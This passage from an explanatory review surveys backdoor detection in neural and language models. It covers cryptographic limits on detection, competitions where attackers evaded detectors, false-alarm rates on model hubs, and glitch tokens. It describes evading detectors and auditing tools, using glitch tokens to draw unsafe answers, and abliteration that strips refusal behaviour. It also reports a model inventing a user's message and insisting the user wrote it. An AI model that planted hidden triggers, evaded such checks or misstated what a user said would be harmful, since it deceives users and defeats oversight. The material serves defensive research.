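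On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by a research version of Claude. One describes a much faster quantum attack on lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which several new encryption standards use to save computing time. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that two problems based on these lattices "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". The theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. A panel of cryptographers who saw the results in advance reported no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattice systems (CIRG, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). They added that other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for these unstructured systems.

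The lattice assumption therefore still stands in December 2026. Even if someone extended the new attack to all lattices, it would not strictly contradict the theorem, which rules out only polynomial-time inspectors. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial. With such an extension, however, someone hiding a backdoor would need a larger network to hide it equally well. For now the attack is far from practical even on the structured lattices it was designed for. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations against the weakest settings of the new standards.

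The other two assumptions are separate. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. The black-box result requires only that some one-way function exists, so it does not depend on any particular algorithm. The lattice results have no bearing on sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

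### The defender's game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender has to judge whether a particular input is the trigger, while the model is in use. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
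2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, and may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function's full description, and guessing wins half the time.

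The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same. Suppose every allowed function outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger could make it the clean function's special input, then choose a different special input for the backdoored function. In both cases the defender would see a function with one random special input, together with an unrelated input.

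With unlimited computing time, the defender can win if the functions are simple enough. The defender collects a small sample of the suspect function's outputs, fits a new function to them, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. Because the backdoor affects few inputs, most small samples contain none of them, so the new function tends to copy the clean behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

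The measure of simplicity is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above a threshold", $d$ is 1. Such rules can give any single number either label, but they can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

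$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, their method loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If it affects one input in a thousand, the method guarantees nothing. Networks with billions of weights can have an enormous VC dimension, so for them the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect a minute share of inputs.

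The method can also take exponential time. A defender limited to polynomial time can win when a fast algorithm exists for learning the functions from examples. But Christiano and colleagues show that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing against all circuits of polynomial size, even when the backdoor changes the output for only one input. This result assumes one-way functions and a form of obfuscation that rewrites two equivalent programs so that nobody can tell which is which. Neural networks can carry out the same computations as these circuits, so no fast defence can work for every network.

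Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When the inputs are random, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. An attacker who wants to change the answer on very few inputs usually has to put the trigger in a very deep leaf. A clean tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one random input in 1,000 to a leaf at least 20 questions deep, so an input that ends up there is suspicious, and the defender can detect it by running the tree once and counting the questions.

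This defence examines how the model reached its answer, as many supporters of inspection hope to do with neural networks. Christiano and colleagues have few other examples of such defences. They also describe a logical formula with a backdoor in which every step receives inputs that are common in normal use, so checking each step separately would not reveal the backdoor.

### Backdoors that attackers plant in practice

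These theorems show that a skilled attacker can hide some backdoors, but not that the backdoors people plant in practice are equally well hidden. Backdoors planted by the most common method provably can't have the same protection.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who influences a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for a defender with as many labelled examples to learn. Planting the backdoor requires the model to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, and the defender could run the same training to learn that rule too.

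Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret. The attacker's success at planting the rule and the defender's success at recovering it rose together when the secret was simple, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

The proof is less helpful to an assessor than it sounds. Before a model is in use, the assessor normally has no labelled triggers to learn from, and recovering the rule is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't apply to someone who edits the weights directly, as a stranger who uploads a model can. Even so, Microsoft's detector caught most of the edited models in its test.

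A 2022 competition tested how far attackers could get by trying to avoid detection. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe its four main tracks, which all used image classifiers. In three of them, entrants had to detect backdoored networks, predict the class that a backdoor forces, or locate its trigger. In the fourth, they built 200 backdoored networks that recognise handwritten digits and tried to get them past existing detectors. The triggers had to work more than 97% of the time. A final round then challenged entrants to detect networks made with one of the best evasion methods. These are the AUROC scores:

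| Networks to detect | Best existing detector | Best new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection track | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Evasion track, ordinary backdoors | 0.94 | – |
| Evasion track, organisers' evasive backdoors | 0.74 | – |
| Evasion track, top three entries | 0.49 to 0.54 | – |
| Final round | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The drop to about 0.5 slightly overstates the attackers' success. The scoring rewarded them for pushing two detectors below 0.5, where a defender could beat chance by reversing the ranking. But a third detector, which the organisers had trained on the attackers' networks, also fell to chance.

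Entrants in the final round then detected networks of this kind perfectly. One of the two winning teams used a classifier that read the weights directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors does not guarantee evading new ones, and that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the weights. This is encouraging for weight analysis, although the final round used only small digit-recognition networks. Locating the trigger remained difficult. The winning method's predicted patches scored only 28% for overlap with the real ones, where 100% is a perfect match.

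This is probably largely because the attackers had settled on their method before the final round, so the defenders could adapt to it. An attacker who can study a published detector can adapt in the same way. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) reports that one 2026 auditing tool's detection rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 20% on seven models altered by someone who knew about the tool.

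### The value of an imperfect test

Supporters of inspection can accept the theorems and still find a test worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. A hub that scans every upload would catch careless attackers and force the others to learn how its scanner works. Several different detectors would help more, because the same change to the model would have to evade all of them without spoiling the backdoor. In the 2021 experiment on the final layer of an image classifier, evading a single test slightly reduced both the network's accuracy and the attack's success rate.

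A detector's value depends on how hard it is to evade. Once an easy evasion method is public, the detector mainly stops attackers who haven't heard of that method. A model hub could keep some detectors secret, but attackers could still learn about them by uploading test models.

People who doubt that inspection can prove a model safe want protection that doesn't depend on finding backdoors. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering at run time, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They warn that defenders can't be certain a model is clean even after trying to remove a known backdoor.

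Provenance, the record of who trained a model, on what data and from which base model, reduces the number of people a user has to trust. A signed release confirms the source, but a dishonest developer or insider could tamper with the model before it is signed.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger safeguard, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the client could supply. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The safeguard also works only if the client knows which procedure to ask for, so it is of little use to a bank that hired the trainer for its expertise.

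The client could also try to disable a possible backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a little extra training can fail to do this, because anyone can rewrite a network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged. The client could instead average the classifier's answers over several slightly noisy copies of each input. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan larger changes, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

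Limited permissions reduce the damage a triggered backdoor can do. A coding assistant that can connect only to approved addresses can't send a company's files to an attacker's server, even if a backdoor triggers the attempt. Requiring a person to approve payments or deletions provides a similar check. Permissions help much less when the model's answer itself causes the harm, as with the loan classifier, because the bank bought the classifier to make loan decisions.

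After an attack, logs that keep full inputs may let investigators find the triggered ones, which no assessor had beforehand. Kaneko lists such investigations among the practical sources of labelled examples. Logs could even expose a backdoor from the white-box theorem, because anyone who has seen one triggered input can set off that backdoor on other inputs. But someone first has to notice that a decision was wrong, and a few improperly approved loans could easily look like ordinary mistakes.

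## Whether the methods work on large models and in large collections

A detector that careful attackers can evade may still catch others, provided it works outside the laboratory. A model hub has to handle larger models than most experiments have used, unfamiliar backdoors, and many harmless fine-tunes. Supporters and critics of inspection disagree about how much of their laboratory performance detectors would keep under these conditions.

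### Model size

Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis becomes less accurate as models grow. In one comparison using the same dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the networks got larger. They suggest that a large network can produce a strong backdoor from many small changes, whereas a small network needs a few big ones.

Suppose a trigger has to raise the score of the attacker's class by 5, and every weight it acts through receives an input of 1. The average change per weight has to be 0.5 if there are 10 weights, but only 0.0005 if there are 10,000. If weights normally vary by about 0.02, the first change is obvious and the second is too small to notice in any single weight. Someone inspecting the model could average over all 10,000 weights, but only if they knew which ones to include. Even then, the average shift would be 2.5 times its expected random variation,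 compared with 79 times for the 10 weights.

Reese and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the trend, partly because larger models also give a detector more features to learn from. With 50 training models and 49 or more features, a linear classifier can almost always separate the clean models from the backdoored ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. It then needs many more examples to learn a real difference between them. The falling accuracy may therefore reflect a shortage of training models as well as a fainter trace of the backdoor. The type of network also matters, since backdoors may show up more clearly in ResNet image classifiers than in the older VGG design.

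In an October 2024 TrojAI round on reinforcement learning, the eight best detectors were less accurate on deeper networks but more accurate on wider ones. They judged 95% of the shallow networks correctly and 84% of the deeper ones, compared with 85% of the narrow networks and 94% of the wider ones. Extra depth and extra width both add weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Not all of these detectors used weight analysis, so the result is only weak evidence about that method.

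Spare capacity may matter more than the number of weights. Reese and colleagues argue that a network working near its limits has little room for a backdoor, while a huge network with a simple task has plenty. By this argument, a backdoor would be easier to hide in a language model fine-tuned only to sort reviews into positive and negative than in the same model used for many tasks, from translation to programming.

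The 2026 studies cover a wide range of sizes:

| Study | What the detector examines | Weights in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | Raw weights | About 2,000 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters | 2 to 3 billion in the base model |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weight differences | 4 billion |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Outputs and activations | 270 million to 14 billion |
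| Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft | Weights of the last feed-forward layer | 8 to 31 billion |
| Hughes and colleagues | Outputs and activations | 1 to 70 billion |

Many models in use fall within this range, including the seven-billion-weight coding model that ProjectDiscovery backdoored, but the largest open-weight models exceed it. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2 (July 2025) has about a trillion, roughly 30 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's test. Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion weights among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. Kabra and colleagues' method is the furthest from working at this scale, because feeding whole weight matrices to a language model becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

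Microsoft's results show that weight analysis can work on large models. Its detector compares each neuron with the others in the same layer, so an edit concentrated in a few neurons can stand out even among billions of weights. The argument about many small changes applies instead to backdoors that training has spread through the network.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

TrojAI's testers checked how specialised the detectors had become by running them on models from other rounds. The detectors were specific to a task and a type of data, so the testers could compare rounds only within one kind of task. They chose three rounds of image classification, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021.

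Detectors that scored well on one set of models often did poorly on another. The team from Arm and UC San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. The August detectors from a team at Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did poorly on the February models, but some of its February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. By February, however, the team had seen all three kinds of test, so these results are better evidence that the detectors work on a range of known backdoors than that they would work on new ones.

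The testers also found ordinary overfitting, in which a detector memorises its training models. Three of the same team's early submissions in the February round scored very well on the training models and poorly on the rest. The next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, which suggests that teams had not exploited their repeated submissions.

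Reese and colleagues found that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt it even when the general idea stayed the same. Huster and colleagues used one procedure for images, text and reinforcement learning, but trained a new classifier for each. A method can therefore work in a new domain even if its detector must be retrained, so a hub would still need labelled models for every kind of network it hosts.

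This is true even among similar language models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, the later version of their adapter study, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for each of three model families, using 500 labelled adapters each time. The most informative statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. A high value of the same statistic can even be suspicious in one family and reassuring in another. The perfect test scores also came from familiar attacks, because the training and test adapters shared the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:".

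How an attacker plants a backdoor can affect detection as much as the model does. In TrojAI's April 2024 language round, four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00, but every backdoored model in that test had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker whose trigger will reach thousands of users may be satisfied with a backdoor that works only sometimes. In an earlier question-answering round, however, the median drop in AUROC for weaker backdoors was less than 0.05.

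In October 2024, every detector submitted for a new round of instruction-following language models had an AUROC below 0.6. Model size is unlikely to be the main cause, since the April models had seven billion weights and the largest in the programme had nine billion. The drop affected both weight analysis and methods that run the model.

### Harmless changes that look like tampering

Most fine-tunes on a hub are presumably harmless, but they differ from their base models in many ways. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a rule that flags a model if some rows of its weight difference from the base model are extreme outliers or if the difference is spectrally concentrated. The rule flagged all three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B in the test: one with a backdoor inserted by direct editing, one with a backdoor learned from poisoned training data, and one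 with a harmless adaptation.

The harmless version had trained on about half as many examples as the poisoned one, so heavier training does not explain the false alarm. But the test included only one model of each kind, which is too few to estimate how often false alarms occur.

Tanveer's full scanner therefore treats unusual weights as a reason to investigate. It also tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, examines activations, and checks the model's output for requests for dangerous actions, such as running a program or downloading a file. Only such requests can produce the verdict "backdoored". Unusual weights or activations alone lead at most to "suspicious".

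In a test on 22 models, the scanner labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a hub that held back every model with either label would have held back all 22. If only the "backdoored" label counts, the scanner raised no false alarms, but with just 17 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16%. Tanveer also refined the rules on these same models, which makes the results look better than they would on new ones. The scanner would probably not label a model "backdoored" if the backdoor made it praise a company, because the output would contain no dangerous request.

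Some legitimate edits are bound to look suspicious. A common way to make an "abliterated" model is to find the direction $r$ that goes with refusing requests, scale it to length 1 and remove it from the output of a weight matrix:

$$W' = W - r\,r^\top W, \qquad \Delta W = -\,r\,(r^\top W)$$

The editor has openly removed a safety feature and may have hidden nothing, yet the weight difference has only one output direction, so its concentration is 100%. Any detector that relies on concentration would have trouble with these models. Reese and colleagues add that compression can leave traces like a backdoor's or hide real ones, and model hubs hold many compressed copies.

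Detectors can also wrongly flag clean models that nobody has edited. In a TrojAI round on Windows malware classifiers, the five best detectors flagged about 83% of the backdoored models, but also about 72% of the clean ones, at the cutoff the testers used. Their average AUROC was 0.72, but AUROC does not show the false-positive rate at a particular cutoff.

### False alarms on a hub

Whether a detector is useful on a hub depends heavily on how many of the models are tampered with. If that share is $p$, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

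$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

For Microsoft's detector of edited neurons, $d$ is 91.4% and $f$ is 9.7%. On 100,000 checkpoints, that would give:

| Tampered checkpoints | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 9,699 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 9,690 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 914 | 9,603 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,140 | 8,730 | 51% |

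When 1 checkpoint in 1,000 is tampered with, only 4.4% of flags would be correct even if the true false-positive rate were 2%, the low end of the plausible range.

The result is still informative. If the initial chance of tampering is 1 in 1,000, a flag raises it to about 1 in 107, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 10,500. A company that already has reason to distrust an uploader might start from 1 in 10, and a flag would then be a good reason to stop and investigate. A detector can therefore be useful to an investigator even if it is nearly useless as an automatic filter.

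The simplest checks can be fast enough to run on large collections. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measuring the size of an adapter's changes takes less than a second on one processor core for a base model with 1.5 billion weights. At one second each, checking the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would take about 38 days on a single core. The check doesn't work once someone has merged the adapter into the base model and the original change can't be recovered.

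A hub could follow a quick check with a slower one. If 1 in 1,000 of its models were tampered with, Microsoft's detector would flag about 320,000 models, and 3,000 of those flags would be correct. Astra could then audit the flagged models. If it performed as it did in Microsoft's test, catching 73% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagging 1% of unedited ones, about 5,300 flags would remain, and 41% of them would be correct. At two hours per audit, 1,000 machines would need 27 days to audit all 320,000 models.

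That is a large improvement, but the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes are probably related, because two of the detector's five features came from studying how language models audited the weights. Both checks may therefore flag the same harmless model. The figures also apply only to the kind of edit Microsoft tested.

If 1 in 1,000 models is flawed, a single detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be correct. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test about 3,300 clean models and get no false alarms. Bulut's test of language-model reviewers, one of the larger recent ones, used 320.

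### How common backdoored models are

Nobody knows which row of the table describes a real hub. TrojAI's scans of public repositories found no coordinated attack, and CLIBE flagged one of 49 popular models but did not show that anyone had tampered with it. Neither result gives a usable estimate for millions of models, most of which are not popular.

Reports of harmful models on hubs often concern malicious code in the model files rather than backdoors in the weights. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes public models that contained real malware. One opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the user's computer, and Hugging Face removed it within two days.

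*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) starts from 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. That label is much broader than "backdoored", so this number doesn't show how many models have backdoors either. The study is more useful for showing how far a problem might spread. Only 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had served as the base for another public model, but those had produced 419 derivatives. The object detector YOLO11 accounted for 100 of the derivatives and had over 54,000 downloads. If a model like that had a backdoor, the models derived from it might inherit it.

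Running a detector on the whole hub would not answer the question. At the detection and false-positive rates from Microsoft's test, it would flag 9.70% of models if none were tampered with and 9.78% if 1 in 1,000 were. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know the detector's false-positive rate on the hub's own models to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. They know it to within about 24 percentage points, and only for the models in Microsoft's test.

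A better approach would be to draw a random sample from the hub, thoroughly investigate every flagged model in it, and count only those in which someone finds a working trigger. The count would be a minimum, since investigators would miss some backdoors. They would also have to rule out shortcuts that a model learned by accident.

### A test that would settle the question

TrojAI's tests on hidden models followed the right basic procedure, but the next test should use models as large as those people deploy, with up to hundreds of billions of weights. To separate the effect of size from a shortage of training data, the testers could give teams different numbers of labelled models at each size. If accuracy on large models kept improving with more examples, those models would still contain a detectable trace. If accuracy stayed low however many examples the teams had, the critics would have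 a strong case.

The hidden set should include base models that no team has trained on and backdoors planted in ways that no team has seen, including unreliable backdoors and ones with no fixed trigger phrase. Variety also matters when testing methods that run the model. Tanveer tried a version of Bullwinkel's extraction method, which recovered the planted sentence in about 31 of 39 outputs from a model with poisoned training data but found nothing in a model with edited weights.

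The clean models matter as much as the backdoored ones. Each backdoored fine-tune should have a clean counterpart made from the same base model, with the same amount of data and the same training settings. The set should also include abliterated, merged and compressed models. Teams should fix their thresholds in advance, and the testers should report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% as well as the AUROC. About 300 backdoored models would be enough to measure a detection rate near 90% to within three or four percentage points.

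The thousands of clean models would be harder to obtain. Reese and colleagues say good reference models became harder to produce as the programme moved to large language models. A hub could supply existing fine-tunes from developers it trusts, along with their training records. If a few of these had unknown backdoors, the measured false-positive rate would be slightly inflated, but investigators could examine the flagged models individually, which would take far less work than training thousands of new ones.

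## Whether inspection finds weaknesses nobody planted

Researchers who plant a backdoor can check whether a detector found it. But most software flaws are accidental, and an assessor looking for an accidental flaw in a network has no list of known flaws to check the results against and usually no flawless version of the model for comparison. Inspection has still found one kind of accidental flaw, tokens the model never properly learned, in many language models.

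### Tokens that training missed

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. The most common method starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text can therefore get its own token even if it rarely appears in the model's training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to a single document that kept repeating a long run of dummy text. Merging also leaves fragments, such as "TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary. It is a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan", and the tokenizer rarely uses it because the whole name has its own token.

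These are called glitch tokens because they can make a model behave strangely. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", which is a single token. A model correctly described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome".

These tokens are easier to find than most faults because each row of the embedding table, unlike weights elsewhere in the network, belongs to a known token. Inspectors also have a simple rule to check, which is that training should have changed the row of every token users can type.

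In most large models, the embedding table is separate from the final matrix that scores the next token. Training then corrects a token's row only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing too large. If a token never appears, nothing counteracts the shrinking, and after $T$ steps the length of its vector is

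$$\lVert e^{(T)} \rVert = \lVert e^{(0)} \rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a step size of 0.0004 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99996. That seems harmless, but after 100,000 steps the vector has about 2% of its original length, and after 500,000 steps about two billionths. The indicator for these models is simply the length of each row, and the shortest rows are the most suspicious.

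Other models are "tied", meaning that they use one matrix for both purposes. The length of a row is less informative there, because the model gives every token some probability at every step, so training keeps adjusting every row. For a token that is never the right answer, the adjustment is always a small step away from the current activation vector $h$:

$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \eta\,\hat{y}_i\,h$$

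This is the same rule that Fields and colleagues applied to the last layer of an image classifier, with the label $y_i$ set to zero. Unused tokens all receive much the same series of pushes, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and compute the cosine distance from this average $u$ to every other row:

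$$1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}$$

If $u$ is (−3, −4), the row (−4, −3) has a distance of 0.04 and is suspicious, while (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

Gemma 3, a family of tied models, has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compares them with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens and reports that, in all four model sizes, the unused tokens were more similar to one another than the ordinary ones were. The difference was smaller in models with longer embedding vectors, which tend to be the larger models.

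### Confirming the candidates

An odd vector doesn't prove that a token causes trouble. Land and Bartolo therefore took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, leaving out tokens that no text can produce, and gave the model prompts that should make it repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. These are some of their results:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed, as share of vocabulary |
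|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The main cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had 200 confirmed tokens, compared with 67 for GPT-2 XL. Qwen1.5 failed on 83% of the tokens tested, so there were probably more such tokens beyond the 2% cutoff.

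Land and Bartolo checked how much the cutoff missed in OLMo v1.7. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed, and 175 of those were in the top 2%, so the embedding table had let them find 92% of the failures with a fiftieth of the prompting. The model's training data is public, and the indicators also closely followed how often each token occurred in it.

This is a much better record than most backdoor detectors have on unfamiliar models. The method needs no labelled examples of bad models and no base model, and Land and Bartolo used it on models from more than a dozen developers. But it depends on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so its unused rows never shrank and the length test didn't work.

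### Embedding tables in current models

The check needs only a model's embedding table, output matrix and tokenizer, so it is practical to run on many models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran it on 291 Hugging Face repositories in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. In 67 of them (23%), at least one token that ordinary text can produce had a vector shorter than a millionth, compared with a length of around 1 for an ordinary vector in these tables.

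All 67 were among the 190 models with separate matrices, and none of the 101 tied models had such a token. Tied models can still have glitch tokens. Gemma 2B is tied, and Land and Bartolo confirmed more glitch tokens in it than in any other model they tested.

Liu and colleagues also tested the explanation on OLMoE, another model with public training data, which has 251 rows that have shrunk almost to nothing. None of the tokens these rows represent appeared in a 364-million-token sample of the training data, while every token that did appear had a row of normal length. All but one of the 251 rows had shrunk to between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, about what the formula predicts for the model's training schedule.

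Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, similarly checked newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B. Valid text in UTF-8, the standard encoding, never contains 13 of the 256 possible byte values, but the models' vocabularies have a token for each. In all four models examined, exactly those 13 byte tokens had vectors that training had evidently never touched. Using vector length to estimate how often a model saw a token worked less well. The estimate for Qwen3.8-27B's bytes was within a factor of four of one based on public text, but vector length stops rising with frequency for very common tokens.

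The short vectors caused a fault that nobody had planned. Models such as Mamba carry a running summary of earlier text, and the current token determines how much of it they read at each step. When that token's vector is almost zero, they read almost nothing, and the gradient for the vector can become more than 10³⁰ times larger. Training software limits gradients by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares. In the usual 32-bit format, the square of any number above 1.84 × 10¹⁹ counts as infinite, and dividing by infinity sets every gradient to zero.

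The software reports no error, so the developer may not notice. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, about 20% of the steps lost their updates in this way. They fixed it with three lines of code that handle the embedding table separately. The fault wastes computing time, but it is a security flaw only if an outsider can deliberately add such tokens to the training text.

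Some developers now look for these tokens before they train a large model. *From Where Words Come* (2026) compares tokenizers for code by training small models with each one and using Land and Bartolo's tool to count the tokens the models fail to learn.

### Glitch tokens as a security problem

An attacker can use glitch tokens to give a model inputs that its safety training didn't cover. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each model they tested, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4%. When they replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, the share fell to 6.1%. Since the wording stayed the same, the tokens themselves must have caused most of the unsafe answers. In an earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues reported that the problem carries over between models, including commercial ones,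 and informed nine developers.

An open model's embedding table can help someone find weaknesses in a closed model. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss has nearly the same vocabulary as GPT-5, so Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used its table to look for tokens that GPT-5 would mishandle. When asked to repeat one of them, the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

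But Finke's results also show where the length test fails. About 936 of the 201,088 tokens listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card had very short vectors, and nearly all of these were reserved tokens or unused bytes. Many of the strange tokens, such as phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites, had unusually long vectors. Finke could not fully explain why. A reader commented that many things affect a vector's length, so length is not conclusive without further experiments.

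Some weaknesses may arise because certain strings appear too often in the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B and finds groups of ethically concerning words among the strongest directions. It attributes these words to over-representation in the training data. An assessor who looked only for tokens that rarely appeared in training would miss them.

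*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared Land and Bartolo's embedding check with a search that runs the model. The search looks for tokens that leave the model most uncertain when it has to repeat them. It starts from one token, uses gradients to estimate which nearby token in the embedding table would cause more uncertainty, and moves to that token. Across ten models, the first 2,000 tokens chosen by the search included 980 glitch tokens on average, while the embedding check found 886, about 90% as many. The gap was much larger for Llama 2 7B, where the search found 532 and the embedding check found 186.

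The number of glitch tokens also depends heavily on the definition. Tang and colleagues asked models to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters, and called the token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that standard, Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451 glitch tokens, or 12% of its vocabulary, and Gemma 4 31B has 36,045, or 14%. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 tokens. These counts aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because one inexact answer was enough to count a token as a glitch. They do suggest that current models handle many more tokens badly than inspecting the embedding table would reveal.

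Some glitches involve no unusual token. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes how the words "see the below", followed by a dash on its own line, made Claude Opus 5 invent the rest of the user's message and then insist that the user had written it. Every word in that prompt is common, so its tokens presumably have normal vectors. A user found the problem by talking to the model.

### Shortcuts in image models

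Glitch tokens stand out from their neighbours because they were left out of training. Shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, are harder to find because the model learns them in the same way as everything else.

TrojAI's testers hoped that the detectors' false alarms might point to weaknesses nobody planted. If several teams' detectors independently flag the same clean model, the model may have a flaw that works like a backdoor. The testers picked out every clean model that at least half the teams had misjudged. They found 126 candidates among the 1,730 clean models in the first 12 rounds. The share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds.

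To find what the candidates had in common, the testers compared them with 10,000 random groups of equally many clean models. In some rounds, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training, which is meant to make a model resist small, deliberate changes to its input. In one round, half of the candidates had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. Reese and colleagues note that the detectors may simply have struggled with unfamiliar datasets.

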